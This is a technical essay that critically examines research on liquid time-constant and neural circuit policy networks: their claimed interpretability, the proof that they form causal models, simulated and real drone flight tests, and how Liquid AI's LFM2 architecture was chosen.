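Neuron-level inspection began with simpler robots. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, borrowed the circuit that makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. They kept its wiring (11 neurons and 28 synapses in their model) and searched at random for parameters that would let it park a small rover. The circuit learned in simulation and then parked a real rover reasonably well. To interpret it, they calculated how strongly each sensory neuron and interneuron pushed a motor neuron's output up or down in each phase of the manoeuvre.

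This network was easier to read than the driving controller. Its inputs were a start signal, the rover's position and the direction it faced, so a person knew what each sensory neuron stood for. The dissertation describes another parking network, with 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters, whose designers assigned a function to every neuron before training. The driving controller's inputs, however, are unlabelled features, and a program chose its connections at random. Any roles its neurons have must come from training, and people have to discover them afterwards.

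Hasani looked for these roles by drawing the car's route from above and colouring it by the activity of one neuron at a time. He made a second drawing for each neuron showing its time constant, which he called its coupling sensitivity. One interneuron became active in left turns and also reacted faster there, and another became active in right turns. One command neuron was on while the car drove straight and off in left turns. Another command neuron handled small corrections on straight stretches. Hasani wrote that every cell in an NCP can be interpreted immediately in this way. The dissertation shows the drawings for all of them but describes only these four and the motor neuron in the text.

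The controller is small enough that a person can look through all the drawings in a few minutes. The drawings suggest good hypotheses, but only interventions can show whether those hypotheses are correct. An engineer could test them by holding a different neuron fixed in each of 19 sets of laps, but the driving study reports no such experiment.

The same dissertation contains an experiment of this kind on LSTMs. Hasani took single units out of trained networks, fed them a sudden step or a steady wave, and measured how strongly and how fast they responded. He used these measurements to predict which units mattered most to the output, then checked the predictions by removing units from the network. He reported that the method worked on LSTMs with millions of parameters. Knowing which units matter explains less than knowing each cell's role, but these predictions were tested by removing units,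 and the roles assigned in the driving controller were not. The result is also in some tension with the later remark that interpretability on this level is impossible for larger models.

### One pattern across many neurons

Hasani also examined the neurons together using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of neurons that captures the most of their joint variation, then a second combination that captures the most of the rest. He left out the steering output so that it couldn't dominate the result. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP, 83% in the CNN, 60% in the CT-RNN and 51% in the LSTM. In the NCP, the first component differed between bends and straight roads, and the second followed finer adjustments.

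A person can therefore summarise the NCP's activity with one number and lose little information. Lechner and colleagues plotted 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells against the steering output to show the contrast. The smaller set is easier to take in, but the number of neurons doesn't explain everything, because the CNN had 1,100 neurons in its fully connected layers and still came second.

This result is in some tension with the claim that each neuron has its own role. If a single combination captures 92% of the variation, most of the network's activity follows one signal, which tracks the bends in the road. The neurons for left and right turns may largely encode the same quantity with opposite signs. That is reasonable for a network that outputs only one number, but it means the 19 descriptions contain far fewer than 19 separate facts. We also learn little from this result about how readable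 an NCP would be if it had to do several things at once. The remaining 8% could matter too, since a rare correction that keeps the car on the road adds almost nothing to the total variation.

### Measuring readability with decision trees

Interpreting drawings is subjective, so Wang and colleagues tried to replace it with a score based on the decision trees they had fitted to each neuron's activity. Each path through a tree is a chain of conditions, such as a pendulum being left of vertical and swinging right, and they treated each chain as a strategy the neuron might represent. They then trained a classifier to predict the chain from the neuron's activity. An engineer could use the classifier to identify the current strategy on a real robot, where the true state may be unknown.

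They scored the neurons in three ways. Response variance measures how much a neuron's activity varies while the same chain of conditions holds, and a low value is better. Modularity measures whether a neuron carries information about one chain and little about the others. The mutual information gap starts from the chain and asks whether one neuron stands out as its representative:

gap = (I₁ − I₂)/H

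Here H is the uncertainty about whether the chain applies, I₁ is the information the best neuron gives about it, and I₂ is the information from the second-best. For example, the gap is 0.2 if H is 1 bit, I₁ is 0.6 bits and I₂ is 0.4 bits. Wang and colleagues also corrected I₂ for overlap between chains, since "moving forward fast" and "moving forward slowly" naturally go together.

They then compared these scores with the length and complexity of the trees, which are closer to what a human reader cares about. In the pendulum task, the mutual information gap correlated moderately with simpler explanations, between 0.43 and 0.51. The other two scores had almost no correlation, ranging from −0.15 to 0.16. The ranking of the networks also depends on the score. In the same task, the LSTM had the lowest response variance of all the networks, at 0.0216, but the smallest mutual information gap of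 the four non-liquid designs, at 0.23. The other three were a fully connected network, a GRU and a continuous-time network called an ODE-RNN. The gaps for these four designs ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 on the pendulum but only from 0.15 to 0.19 on the running robot, so their neurons had less distinct roles in the harder task.

The comparison favoured the NCP in one respect. Wang and colleagues interpreted only the command neurons in the NCP, but the whole recurrent state in the LSTM, GRU, ODE-RNN and CfC. The NCP's score therefore left out the interneurons, which do much of the sorting of features. The NCP's shorter descriptions in the running task are evidence that its command neurons are easy to describe, but they don't cover the whole controller.

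### Liquid neurons or sparse wiring?

An NCP combines an unusual neuron, the LTC, with an unusual wiring, and Farsang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. In an LTC, a synapse's conductance depends on the activity of the sending neuron, as in an animal's chemical synapses. Farsang and colleagues showed that a classic CT-RNN corresponds to a network of electrical synapses, whose conductance is fixed. They trained both kinds of neuron, with NCP wiring and with full connections, on recordings of summer and winter driving. The networks then drove in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds new views of the road from real recordings.

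To measure interpretability, the researchers correlated each neuron's activity with the curvature of the road and averaged the absolute values over the network. They also counted how many of 125 drives per season ended off the road. The table gives the results, with crash rates measured on images with noise of variance 0.2.

| Network | Parameters | Correlation with the road, summer / winter | Crash rate with noise, summer / winter |
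|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| LTC, fully connected, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 482 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| CT-RNN, fully connected, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

Farsang and colleagues concluded that both the wiring and the chemical synapses help, but their results give little evidence that liquid neurons make a network easier to interpret. The three networks with 19 neurons have nearly the same correlations, and the differences are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.3. One of the three, an ordinary CT-RNN with sparse wiring, has no liquid neurons and only about a quarter of the liquid NCP's parameters. An engineer who wanted neurons that follow the road could use that network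 instead.

Only the fully connected CT-RNN did badly, and it differs from the 19-neuron networks in both size and wiring. The study has no fully connected CT-RNN with 19 neurons, so we can't tell which difference explains the result. In summer, the correlation also fell from 0.65 to 0.57 when the CT-RNN with NCP wiring grew from 19 neurons to 64. That drop is at least consistent with *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*, which studies NCPs that fly to a goal and avoid obstacles, and attributes neuron-level interpretation to the small number of neurons.

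The correlation is also a limited measure of readability. A network in which all 19 neurons copied the steering signal would get the highest possible score, and a neuron with a distinct job, such as detecting glare, would lower the score.

The evidence for liquid neurons is stronger on driving quality. With 19 neurons and NCP wiring, the liquid network crashed less often than the CT-RNN in both seasons and steered more smoothly. When the number of parameters is matched instead, the advantage in crashes disappears. The CT-RNN with 64 neurons left the road in about 6 of 125 noisy summer drives and the liquid NCP in about 14, though the liquid network did slightly better in winter. None of the networks with NCP wiring crashed in clean conditions or at the lower noise level of 0.1. These results weaken Lechner's explanation of the 2020 crash test, which compared the liquid NCP with a fully connected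 CT-RNN, the weakest of the five designs tested here.

Farsang's coauthors include Lechner, Hasani, Rus and Radu Grosu, who supervised Hasani's dissertation. The decision-tree study came from the MIT group, again with Hasani and Rus. All the measurements of NCP readability described so far therefore come from people who developed the networks. That is normal for a young method, and these researchers published several results unfavorable to it, including the LSTM's better performance on recordings and the CT-RNN's high correlation with the road. Outsiders can also check the work, because the group has released its code and test-drive data and offers the full 193-gigabyte dataset on request.

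## The argument that liquid networks are causal

Hasani called the saliency maps of the driving networks their "learned causal structure", but later acknowledged to Zewe that the group had not quantified the pattern. The group then looked for a mathematical reason why an NCP would focus on the road. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) presents the result, a proof about the LTC equation and a series of simulated drone flights. The proof applies to any LTC, trained or not, while the flights test particular trained networks, so either could succeed without the other.

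### Structural and dynamic causal models

A structural causal model describes a system as a list of variables, with a rule for computing each one from its direct causes:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, called its parents, and Uᵢ for chance influences that the model doesn't explain. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives a graph without loops. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the others unchanged.

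The network that steers by roadside bushes shows why the arrows matter. Suppose the curve of the road determines both where the bushes stand and how the car should steer. In recordings, the bushes then predict the steering perfectly. If a gardener replants them in a straight line, the rule for the bushes changes, but the correct steering still depends only on the road. A purely statistical model of the recordings can't predict that the correct steering will stay the same, because the recordings would look identical if the car should follow the bushes.

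Dynamic causal models come from neuroscience, where Karl Friston, Lee Harrison and Will Penny introduced them in 2003 to study how regions of the brain influence one another. The model is a differential equation, and it allows loops:

dx/dt = (A + IB)x + CI

Here x contains the activity of each brain region, and I is an input that the experimenter controls, such as a flash of light. The matrix A describes how the regions influence one another when there is no input. B describes how the input changes those influences, and C describes how the input drives the regions directly. If the influence of one region on another is 0.5 in A and the matching entry in B is 0.4, switching the input from 0 to 1 raises the influence to 0.9.

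For a more general system dx/dt = F(x, I), the matrices are derivatives of F:

A = ∂F/∂x at I = 0, B = ∂²F/∂x∂I, C = ∂F/∂I at x = 0

In brain research, the causal meaning of these numbers comes largely from how researchers use the equation. They decide beforehand which region each entry of x represents, control the stimulus, and compare several possible sets of connections between regions with the recorded activity.

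### What Proposition 1 proves

According to Proposition 1 of Vorbach and colleagues, an LTC can account for internal and external interventions through its weights, and therefore forms a dynamic causal model, if its function f is Lipschitz-continuous. This condition means that the output of f never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Proving the proposition requires showing that the equation has a unique solution and that the coefficients B and C exist.

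The uniqueness of the solution follows from the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a standard result. Uniqueness makes the network causal only in the engineering sense that its outputs don't depend on future inputs, which is also true of LSTMs and text-generating transformers.

To find the coefficients, Vorbach and colleagues set f = tanh(Wᵣx + WI + b), where Wᵣ contains the weights between neurons and W the weights from the input. Let E stand for the level towards which a synapse pulls the neuron (the LTC equation calls it A, which would clash with the matrix). The derivatives are then

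C = W(1 − f²)E

B = W(f² − 1)[2Wᵣf(E − x) + 1]

These are correct, and a single neuron with no connection to itself illustrates them. With Wᵣ = 0, W = 1, E = 1 and f = 0, C = 1 and B = −1. A small input pushes the neuron's state up and, because the liquid time constant depends on the input, also makes the state decay faster.

The match with a dynamic causal model is only approximate. B is a fixed matrix in Friston's equation, but in an LTC it depends on x and f, so it changes from moment to moment. The two agree near a chosen state and input, but nearly any smooth system would match the equation as well there, because the equation is a Taylor approximation, which describes a curve by its derivatives at one point.

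More seriously, the proposition doesn't mention training, data or the environment. An LTC with random weights satisfies it. So does an LTC that steers by the bushes, and in that network C measures how strongly the bushes affect each neuron. Satisfying the proposition therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the right cause.

The proof also uses the word "intervention" in a different sense. In a structural causal model, an intervention changes something in the system that the model describes, whereas the interventions in the proof are the network's inputs and changes to its own weights. A thermostat's state also responds to input, but we wouldn't conclude that the thermostat represents what makes a room warm. To be a causal model of a drone flight, an LTC would need neurons that stand for quantities such as the distance to the target, but the proof doesn't link the neurons to anything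 outside the network.

Some robots do use a causal model of this kind. Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, gave a corridor robot a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph of causes with a probability table for each variable. Its named variables include the change in distance to the goal, the total rotation over eight seconds, and how competent the robot would look to a person. When the predicted competence is low, the software searches for a velocity that would raise it and overrides the standard controller. The model's predictions agreed closely with a person's judgments (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The method helped in corners and around obstacles but did little where the standard controller was already nearly optimal. The named variables can still be the wrong ones, but an engineer can check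 each causal link in the graph against what the robot does.

### Other networks meet the same conditions

Vorbach and colleagues contrast the LTC with a neural ODE, a network that computes the rate of change of its own state. They write the neural ODE as dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), where θ stands for the weights, and argue that it can't account for external interventions because it has no input-dependent terms. The 2021 preprint put this more strongly in a heading, "Neural ODEs are not causal models", which the published version softened. The conclusion follows from leaving the input, I, out of the equation, but the ODE-RNN, the version of this design that flew the drones in their experiments, does receive camera images.

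Putting the input back changes the result. For the older continuous-time recurrent network, F = −x/τ + tanh(Wᵣx + WI + b), and the coefficients are

C = W(1 − f²)

B = −2WWᵣf(1 − f²)

Both are usually nonzero, and the solution is again unique. The remaining difference is that when Wᵣ is zero, B disappears in the older network but not in the LTC, because the input changes the LTC's time constant even without recurrent connections.

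LSTMs also have this feature. An LSTM updates its memory c by multiplying the old value by a forget gate g and adding new content u, so the change in one step is (g − 1)c + u. Suppose that g and u depend only on the current input I, with g = σ(wI + b), where σ is the sigmoid. The coefficient that corresponds to B is wg(1 − g), which equals 0.5 when w = 2 and g = 0.5. The derivative of u with respect to I corresponds to C. A GRU is even closer to the LTC, because its state changes by z(h̃ − h) per step, where z is a gate and h̃ is a proposed new state, and this has the same form as the LTC's synaptic term, f(E − x). Mamba's input-dependent update would also pass this test.

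Vorbach and colleagues accept that an LSTM's gates can count as an implicit intervention on the network's state, but say that a direct proof isn't feasible because LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models. They also say their saliency maps suggest that gating doesn't help causality. The lack of a proof would at most leave open whether LSTMs are causal, and it is hard to see what a proof would need beyond the derivatives above, which are the same ones they calculate for the LTC. The maps can't settle the question either, because they were made with VisualBackProp, which shows only what the convolutional layers respond to.

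*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (Tumma, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) describes the function that blends the CfC's two networks as an adaptive gate. If gating counts against an LSTM, it should count against the CfC, a liquid network that the group also calls causal. Proposition 1 doesn't cover the CfC in any case, because the trained version follows a different equation from the LTC.

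### Does training produce a causal model?

Vorbach and colleagues next claim that training an LTC by gradient descent yields a causal model. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce an error, here the difference between the network's flight direction and an expert's. To calculate each adjustment, the software works backwards from the error through the network's earlier states. Because an LTC's solution is unique, a solver can retrace the same states in reverse. Vorbach and colleagues conclude that the interventions in Proposition 1 help the network learn the causal mapping at every training step.

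Retracing the states gives a gradient, but software can also calculate one for an LSTM. In both cases, the gradient's only information about the task comes from the recorded images and the expert's actions. Suppose the target, a red cube, stands next to a white post in every recording. A network that flies to the post has the same error as one that flies to the cube, so training on that error does not favor the cube. Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a network to copy an expert, call this problem causal confusion.

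An architecture might still make the cube easier to learn than the post. Hasani made a claim of this kind to Zewe, saying that causality emerged from the choice of network, without any added constraints. It could be true, but the proof doesn't compare the two solutions, so support for it has to come from experiments.

### Simulated drones

Vorbach and colleagues ran their experiments in Microsoft's AirSim flight simulator. The networks learned from camera images alone to copy an expert program, which planned paths around obstacles using simulated laser scans. In one task the drone flew to a red cube less than 25 metres away. In another it chased a moving cube, and in a third, called hiking, it flew to a series of markers.

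The group compared an NCP with an LSTM, an ODE-RNN and a CT-GRU (a continuous-time GRU). Each had 32 recurrent units after identical convolutional layers, and all were trained with the same learning rate, which makes this comparison fairer than the one used for the driving maps. The group also tested a convolutional network without memory (CNN) as another baseline. All the training flights took place in clear weather. The table gives the percentage of closed-loop flights that succeeded, out of 50 for each entry.

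| Task and conditions | NCP | CT-GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static target, clear | 48 | 40 | 24 | 18 | 36 |
| Static target, fog | 40 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| Static target, light rain | 52 | 60 | 22 | 18 | 32 |
| Static target, heavy rain | 60 | 32 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Static target, occlusion | 32 | 28 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Chasing, clear | 78 | 38 | 66 | 52 | 50 |
| Chasing, fog | 52 | 36 | 62 | 42 | 42 |
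| Chasing, light rain | 84 | 48 | 56 | 62 | 54 |
| Chasing, heavy rain | 54 | 42 | 44 | 44 | 28 |
| Hiking, clear | 30 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Chance can noticeably affect a success rate measured over 50 flights. The standard error of a success rate p over n flights is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 7 percentage points for the NCP's 48%. The standard error of the difference between 48% and 40% is about 10 points, which is more than the 8-point gap. But in the hiking test, the NCP completed 15 flights and the next best network only 2. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

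The NCP's lead over its closest rival also exceeds two standard errors for the static target in heavy rain and for chasing in light rain. In clear-weather chasing, its lead over the LSTM is only about 1.3 standard errors. The CT-GRU did better than the NCP with the static target in light rain, and the LSTM did better when chasing in fog, but both gaps are within the noise. The NCP still came first in eight of the ten conditions, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

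These numbers don't fully support the written claims. Vorbach and colleagues say that only LTC-based models could complete the tasks in closed loop, but the LSTM completed two thirds of its clear-weather chases. They also report that heavy rain reduced every model's performance, but the NCP's success rate with the static target rose from 48% to 60%. Zewe's article cites chasing an object through a rainstorm as an example of NCPs outperforming the other models, but their lead in heavy rain was 27 flights to 22, a difference of about one standard error.

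In both the preprint and the published version, the CNN's success rate with occlusion is 14% in the text but 4% in the table. The text also puts this rate at least 50% below those of the recurrent networks, the lowest of which is 20%. Only 4% fits that description, so the table is probably right.

Scores on recordings again predicted flight performance poorly. On recorded chases through the redwood forest, the NCP did worst of the four recurrent networks. On recorded forest hikes, the ODE-RNN did best by a wide margin, but it completed only 2 of its 50 hiking flights.

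Vorbach and colleagues attribute the NCP's success at hiking to its causal structure. Part of its lead over the other networks may come from errors compounding over a long task. If a hike had three stages, a network that completed each stage 67% of the time would finish 30% of its hikes, and one that completed each stage 34% of the time would finish 4%. The NCP would still be about twice as reliable per stage, but that difference doesn't require that only the NCP learned the task's causal structure.

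In the static-target task, the program placed the cube at random, so a drone could not reach it reliably by following familiar scenery. The CNN reached it in 36% of flights, so it must have been getting some information from the cube. The networks that did worse than the NCP may have failed because they responded to the cube unreliably, lost track of it, or steered badly, rather than because they had learned a different cue. The experiment also can't show which part of the NCP helped, since it includes neither a fully connected LTC network nor a network with NCP wiring and an older type of neuron.

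### Flights outside the training woods

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) moved the work to a real quadcopter in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. "Out of distribution" means in conditions that differ from the training data. A human pilot recorded flights towards five targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter, so the training data included the change of season, unlike in the test that Rus described to VentureBeat.

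Before training, Chahine and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the recordings and added noise. They also created artificial approaches to a target by cropping one photograph more and more tightly, so that the target seemed to grow and move to the centre. The target's position in each frame determined the steering command. For example, a target 50 pixels to one side produced a turn command of 0.5. The artificial clips enlarged the training set by more than 2.5 times.

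Chahine and colleagues write that the networks had to learn the task without guidance about the object, but the artificial clips provided such guidance. To make the clips, a person or program had to know where the target was in the photograph, and the commands then depended on that position alone. The clips therefore trained the networks directly to steer by that part of the image. This matters for the causal claim because it means that the focus on the target did not come from the architecture alone, though it doesn't explain why some networks learned to focus on the target better than others.

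In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 2 metres and kept the chair centred for 10 seconds. The group flew each network 40 times in each of four places: the training woods, a different spot in neighbouring woods, a campus lawn among buildings, and a brick patio with other chairs, some also red. Besides the LSTM and the ODE-RNN, the comparison networks were a GRU-ODE, which combines a GRU with a differential equation, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies learned filters across a sequence of frames. The table gives success rates in percent.

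| Network | Training woods | Other woods | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| GRU-ODE | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| TCN | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these networks uses attention. In the 2021 study, Vorbach and colleagues explained that attention-based designs require the user to fix in advance how much past input the network uses. That may be a fair reason to exclude those designs, but without them neither study can show how liquid networks rank against transformers.

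On the patio, both liquid networks beat the LSTM by more than two standard errors. On the lawn, the CfC was clearly best, but the LSTM succeeded in 25 flights and the NCP in 23, which is effectively a tie. According to the abstract, this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks, in both their differential-equation and closed-form versions. The lawn results don't support that claim for the NCP, which is the differential-equation version.

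The results for the two liquid networks also fit the theory poorly. Chahine and colleagues explain the robustness by citing the proof that LTCs are dynamic causal models. That proof applies to the NCP, which consists of LTC neurons, but not to the CfC. Yet the CfC did far better on the lawn and somewhat better on the patio. If the property in Proposition 1 explained the robustness, we would not expect the CfC to do better.

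Tests at longer distances favoured liquid networks more strongly, though with only ten flights each. From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, the CfC reached the chair nine times, the NCP five times, the ODE-RNN once and the LSTM never. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and the NCP once. The same results include a 5% success rate for the TCN from 10 metres, which is impossible with ten flights. When the group rotated the chair on the lawn, the LSTM's success rate halved, while the CfC's fell by about 10% at 90 degrees.

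### What the flight study means by "causal"

Chahine and colleagues say their main motivation was "task understanding" rather than causality in the abstract. They describe the flights as a short causal chain in which the task determines the positions of the drone and its surroundings, and those positions determine the camera images. A network that understands this chain should fly forward because the task requires it, not because the images suggest the drone is already moving forward. Its motion should also depend on the target, not on other things that happen to appear with it. They report that with the altered training data, almost all the networks met the first requirement, but many failed to depend on the target alone.

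This definition is about behaviour, and the study includes some good tests of it. In one, people moved the chair and counted how many positions the drone followed it to. Moving the chair is an intervention on the supposed cause, so a drone that follows it must be responding to the chair or to something that moves with it. On the lawn, the CfC followed for 8.8 positions on average and the LSTM for 5.8. In another test, the drone had to fly to three chairs in turn among distracting objects, including two other red chairs. The CfC completed 70% of its attempts (14 of 20) and the LSTM 30%. The CfC was more reliable in both tests, but the LSTM also followed the chair, so the two networks differ in degree.

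The study also weakens the earlier argument from saliency maps. Chahine and colleagues describe flights in which the LSTM's convolutional layers highlighted the target but the drone flew away from it or toward a distracting object. They also found that altering the training images greatly improved the maps of every network, which suggests that the maps depend heavily on the training data.

### Explanations that do not require a causal model

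Tumma and colleagues, who include Lechner, Hasani and Rus, offer another explanation for the robustness of CfCs. They trained recurrent networks to copy an expert playing two Atari games and controlling a simulated running robot, then tested them in closed loop under altered conditions. In the game Seaquest, the networks with the best average performance across five alterations were CfCs whose recurrent connections had low rank, meaning that the connections could pass on only a few independent patterns of activity.

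Tumma and colleagues trace this to two measurable properties. One is the length of a network's memory, which they estimate from the spectral radius of its recurrent weights. In a simple linear network, a spectral radius of 0.9 leaves about 12% of a signal after 20 steps, while a radius of 0.5 leaves about a millionth. Trained CfCs had much lower spectral radii than LSTMs. They argue, as Hasani did about lane keeping, that a short memory helps in tasks where only recent images matter. The other property is how much the recurrent weights amplify a disturbance and in how many directions they spread it. A network that damps disturbances stays closer to its normal behaviour when the images change.

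Neither property requires a model of cause and effect, and engineers could give both to a network that isn't liquid. Tumma and colleagues still call liquid representations "provably causal", citing the 2021 proof. Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the drone results. Vorbach and colleagues thought that hiking required a much longer memory than an LSTM's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a short memory helps. Damping can't be the full explanation either. When Chahine and colleagues altered recorded images, the LSTM was among the steadiest networks after the liquid ones, yet it did badly on the patio.

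The evidence that sparse wiring helps is weaker in this study than in the driving experiments. Very sparse connections did not give the CfCs the robustness that low rank did. The tasks differ, so this doesn't overturn the lane-keeping results, but it is a reason not to assume that sparsity improves robustness in general.

The group also revised its view of the vision layers. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) studied the "causality gap", the loss of performance when a network trained on recordings starts to control what it sees. The conference version (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that with proper training, all the vision architectures did equally well in familiar conditions and the gap closed. In unfamiliar conditions, model size mattered most, whatever the architecture. They compared networks that process images, not recurrent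 controllers, so the result doesn't directly contradict the flight study. But it shows that a failure in closed loop can come from poor training rather than from an architecture's inability to capture causes.

### From robustness to causality

Robust behaviour can be evidence of a causal model under the right conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that if an agent makes good decisions after any of a large set of interventions on its environment, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and its probabilities from those decisions alone. The observer combines interventions in different proportions and finds the points at which the agent's best choice switches. If the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible, the reconstructed model is only approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the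 shortfall.

The drone tests fall far short of these conditions. The theorem requires good decisions under all mixtures of interventions on the variables that affect success, but the flights covered only a handful of places and disturbances. The patio tests also changed the scenery and added distracting chairs at the same time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of vision-based driving, argues for separating such factors and measuring robustness by which of them change and how many.

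The theorem also assumes that changes in the environment can change the best policy. In the flight tests, the best policy was always to approach the chair, so a controller that detected the chair and ignored everything else could succeed in all four places without any causal knowledge. The proof also excludes tasks in which the agent's actions affect its success by changing the environment, as a drone's actions do whenever it moves. The shortfall was also not small, since even the CfC failed in 13 of its 40 patio flights.

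If a controller did meet the theorem's conditions, its architecture wouldn't matter, so an LSTM or a transformer with the same record would also have learned a causal model. The flights support a narrower causal claim about behaviour, that in these tasks the target's position controlled the liquid networks' steering more reliably than it controlled the steering of the recurrent networks they were compared with, especially in unfamiliar places. To test whether the networks also model causes, researchers could add a crosswind that changes the best steering command, look for the wind's strength in the hidden state, and then alter that value to see whether the drone corrects for a wind that isn't there.

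## What Liquid AI's commercial models are made of

Findings about the small liquid networks apply to Liquid AI's language models, which have up to 24 billion parameters, only to the extent that the two share a design. Since 2025 the company has published enough about its models for outsiders to compare the two designs part by part.

### Making liquid dynamics run in parallel

An LTC has to run in order because f depends on the network's state. In 2022 Hasani, Lechner and colleagues tried to bring liquid dynamics into S4, a state-space model with fixed matrices that a computer can apply to a whole sequence at once. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) gives the equation of the result, Liquid-S4, as

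dx/dt = (A + B⊙f)x + B⊙f

where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. As in the LTC equation, f appears in both terms. But the equation is linear in x only if f depends on the input alone. A version that runs in parallel therefore has to give up the feedback from the state to the time constant.

An example with a single-number state shows what the change adds to S4. The ordinary SSM follows hₜ = ahₜ₋₁ + buₜ, where u is the input, and the liquid version follows hₜ = (a + buₜ)hₜ₋₁ + buₜ. If the state starts at zero, the liquid version's state after two steps is abu₁ + bu₂ + b²u₁u₂. The ordinary SSM produces only the first two terms. The third term multiplies the two inputs together, so the state also depends on how they combine. In its developers' own tests, Liquid-S4 beat S4 on a benchmark of long sequences.

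Input-dependent updates can also help a model track state, which means following something through a series of changes, such as a ball under cups as the cups are swapped. If each input selects its own matrix, the product of the matrices gives the combined effect of all the swaps. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) builds a close relative of Liquid-S4 on this principle and reports that a fixed number of layers can track state over sequences of any length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba need more layers as the sequence grows. This advantage in capability has no direct bearing on whether anyone can read the state.

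Hasani told The Cognitive Revolution that Liquid-S4 introduced input-dependent SSMs about a year and a half before Mamba. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also credits another model, S5, in tracing Mamba's development. S5 showed how to compute changing linear updates efficiently in parallel.

### The first LFMs and the STAR search

Liquid AI announced its first language models in autumn 2024, with 1.3, 3.1 and 40.3 billion parameters. *Liquid Foundation Models* describes the models' building blocks as linear operators whose action depends on the input, arranged in groups of layers that share weights. It gives no equation for these operators and no layer counts. The company withheld the weights to protect its competitive position, and said the name "Liquid" was a homage to its roots in adaptive systems.

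In the announcement, Liquid AI also made an early version of the "white box" argument, claiming that it could analyse the models' dynamics with classical signal-processing methods and probe their internals. The company gave no example, and nobody outside it could try this without the weights.

A more precise account of the operators came from Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, a paper from Liquid AI on designing architectures automatically. They define a linear input-varying operator as

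yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(x)xⱼ

Each output yᵢ is a weighted sum of the tokens xⱼ, with weights Tᵢⱼ that depend on the input. In attention, the weight comes from a match score between two tokens. In a gated convolution, the weight is Tᵢⱼ = CᵢKᵢ₋ⱼBⱼ, where K depends only on the distance between the tokens, and B and C depend on the tokens themselves.

This definition is very broad. It started from attention, so calling a layer "input-varying" does not distinguish an LFM from a transformer. The original liquid neuron fits the definition less well, because an LTC's state update is nonlinear and the recurrences that Thomas and colleagues list all have linear updates.

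STAR searches for good combinations of these operators by imitating evolution. It encodes each layer as five numbers, which specify the type of operator and what the layer shares with others. The software scores a population of these codes, combines pairs of the better ones and makes random changes. The scores in the paper were perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), parameter count and the size of the cache, which stores information about earlier tokens. The researchers evaluated eight designs optimised for quality and cache size. Seven did at least as well as standard hybrids, with caches up to 37% smaller.

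The company then used STAR to design a phone model called Hyena Edge. According to Liquid AI's *Convolutional Multi-Hybrids for Edge Devices*, the search started from 16 candidates and ran for 24 generations.

### What the LFM2 search measured

LFM2 was the first generation whose design Liquid AI described in full. The launch post, *Introducing LFM2*, credits a modified version of STAR with finding the architecture. The technical report calls STAR an "earlier academic prototype" and says that perplexity and cache size had not reliably predicted a model's task scores or its speed on a device. The company therefore measured task scores and on-device speed directly for LFM2.

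The team judged each candidate on quality, latency and memory. To measure quality, it trained the candidates on the same data and ran more than 50 internal evaluations, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, tool use and several languages. It also timed how quickly each candidate read a prompt, produced its first token and produced each later one, and recorded peak memory use with 4,000 and 32,000 tokens of context. It ran the timing and memory tests mainly on the processors of a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop. The team discarded candidates that exceeded the device limits and kept those that no other candidate beat on all three criteria at once.

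The search space included CfC, Liquid-S4, S4, S5, Mamba and Mamba-2, along with several kinds of attention and convolution. Many of these blocks already contain a short convolution next to a longer-range component. To see which part was responsible for any gain, the team let the search keep either the whole block or only the short convolution.

At every model size, the search produced the same kind of design, with mostly gated short convolution layers and a minority of attention layers. Liquid AI reports that adding state-space, linear-attention or extra convolution layers did not improve overall quality within the same device limits, and usually made speed or memory use worse. The company's most thorough search included two liquid designs as options, but the resulting models use neither.

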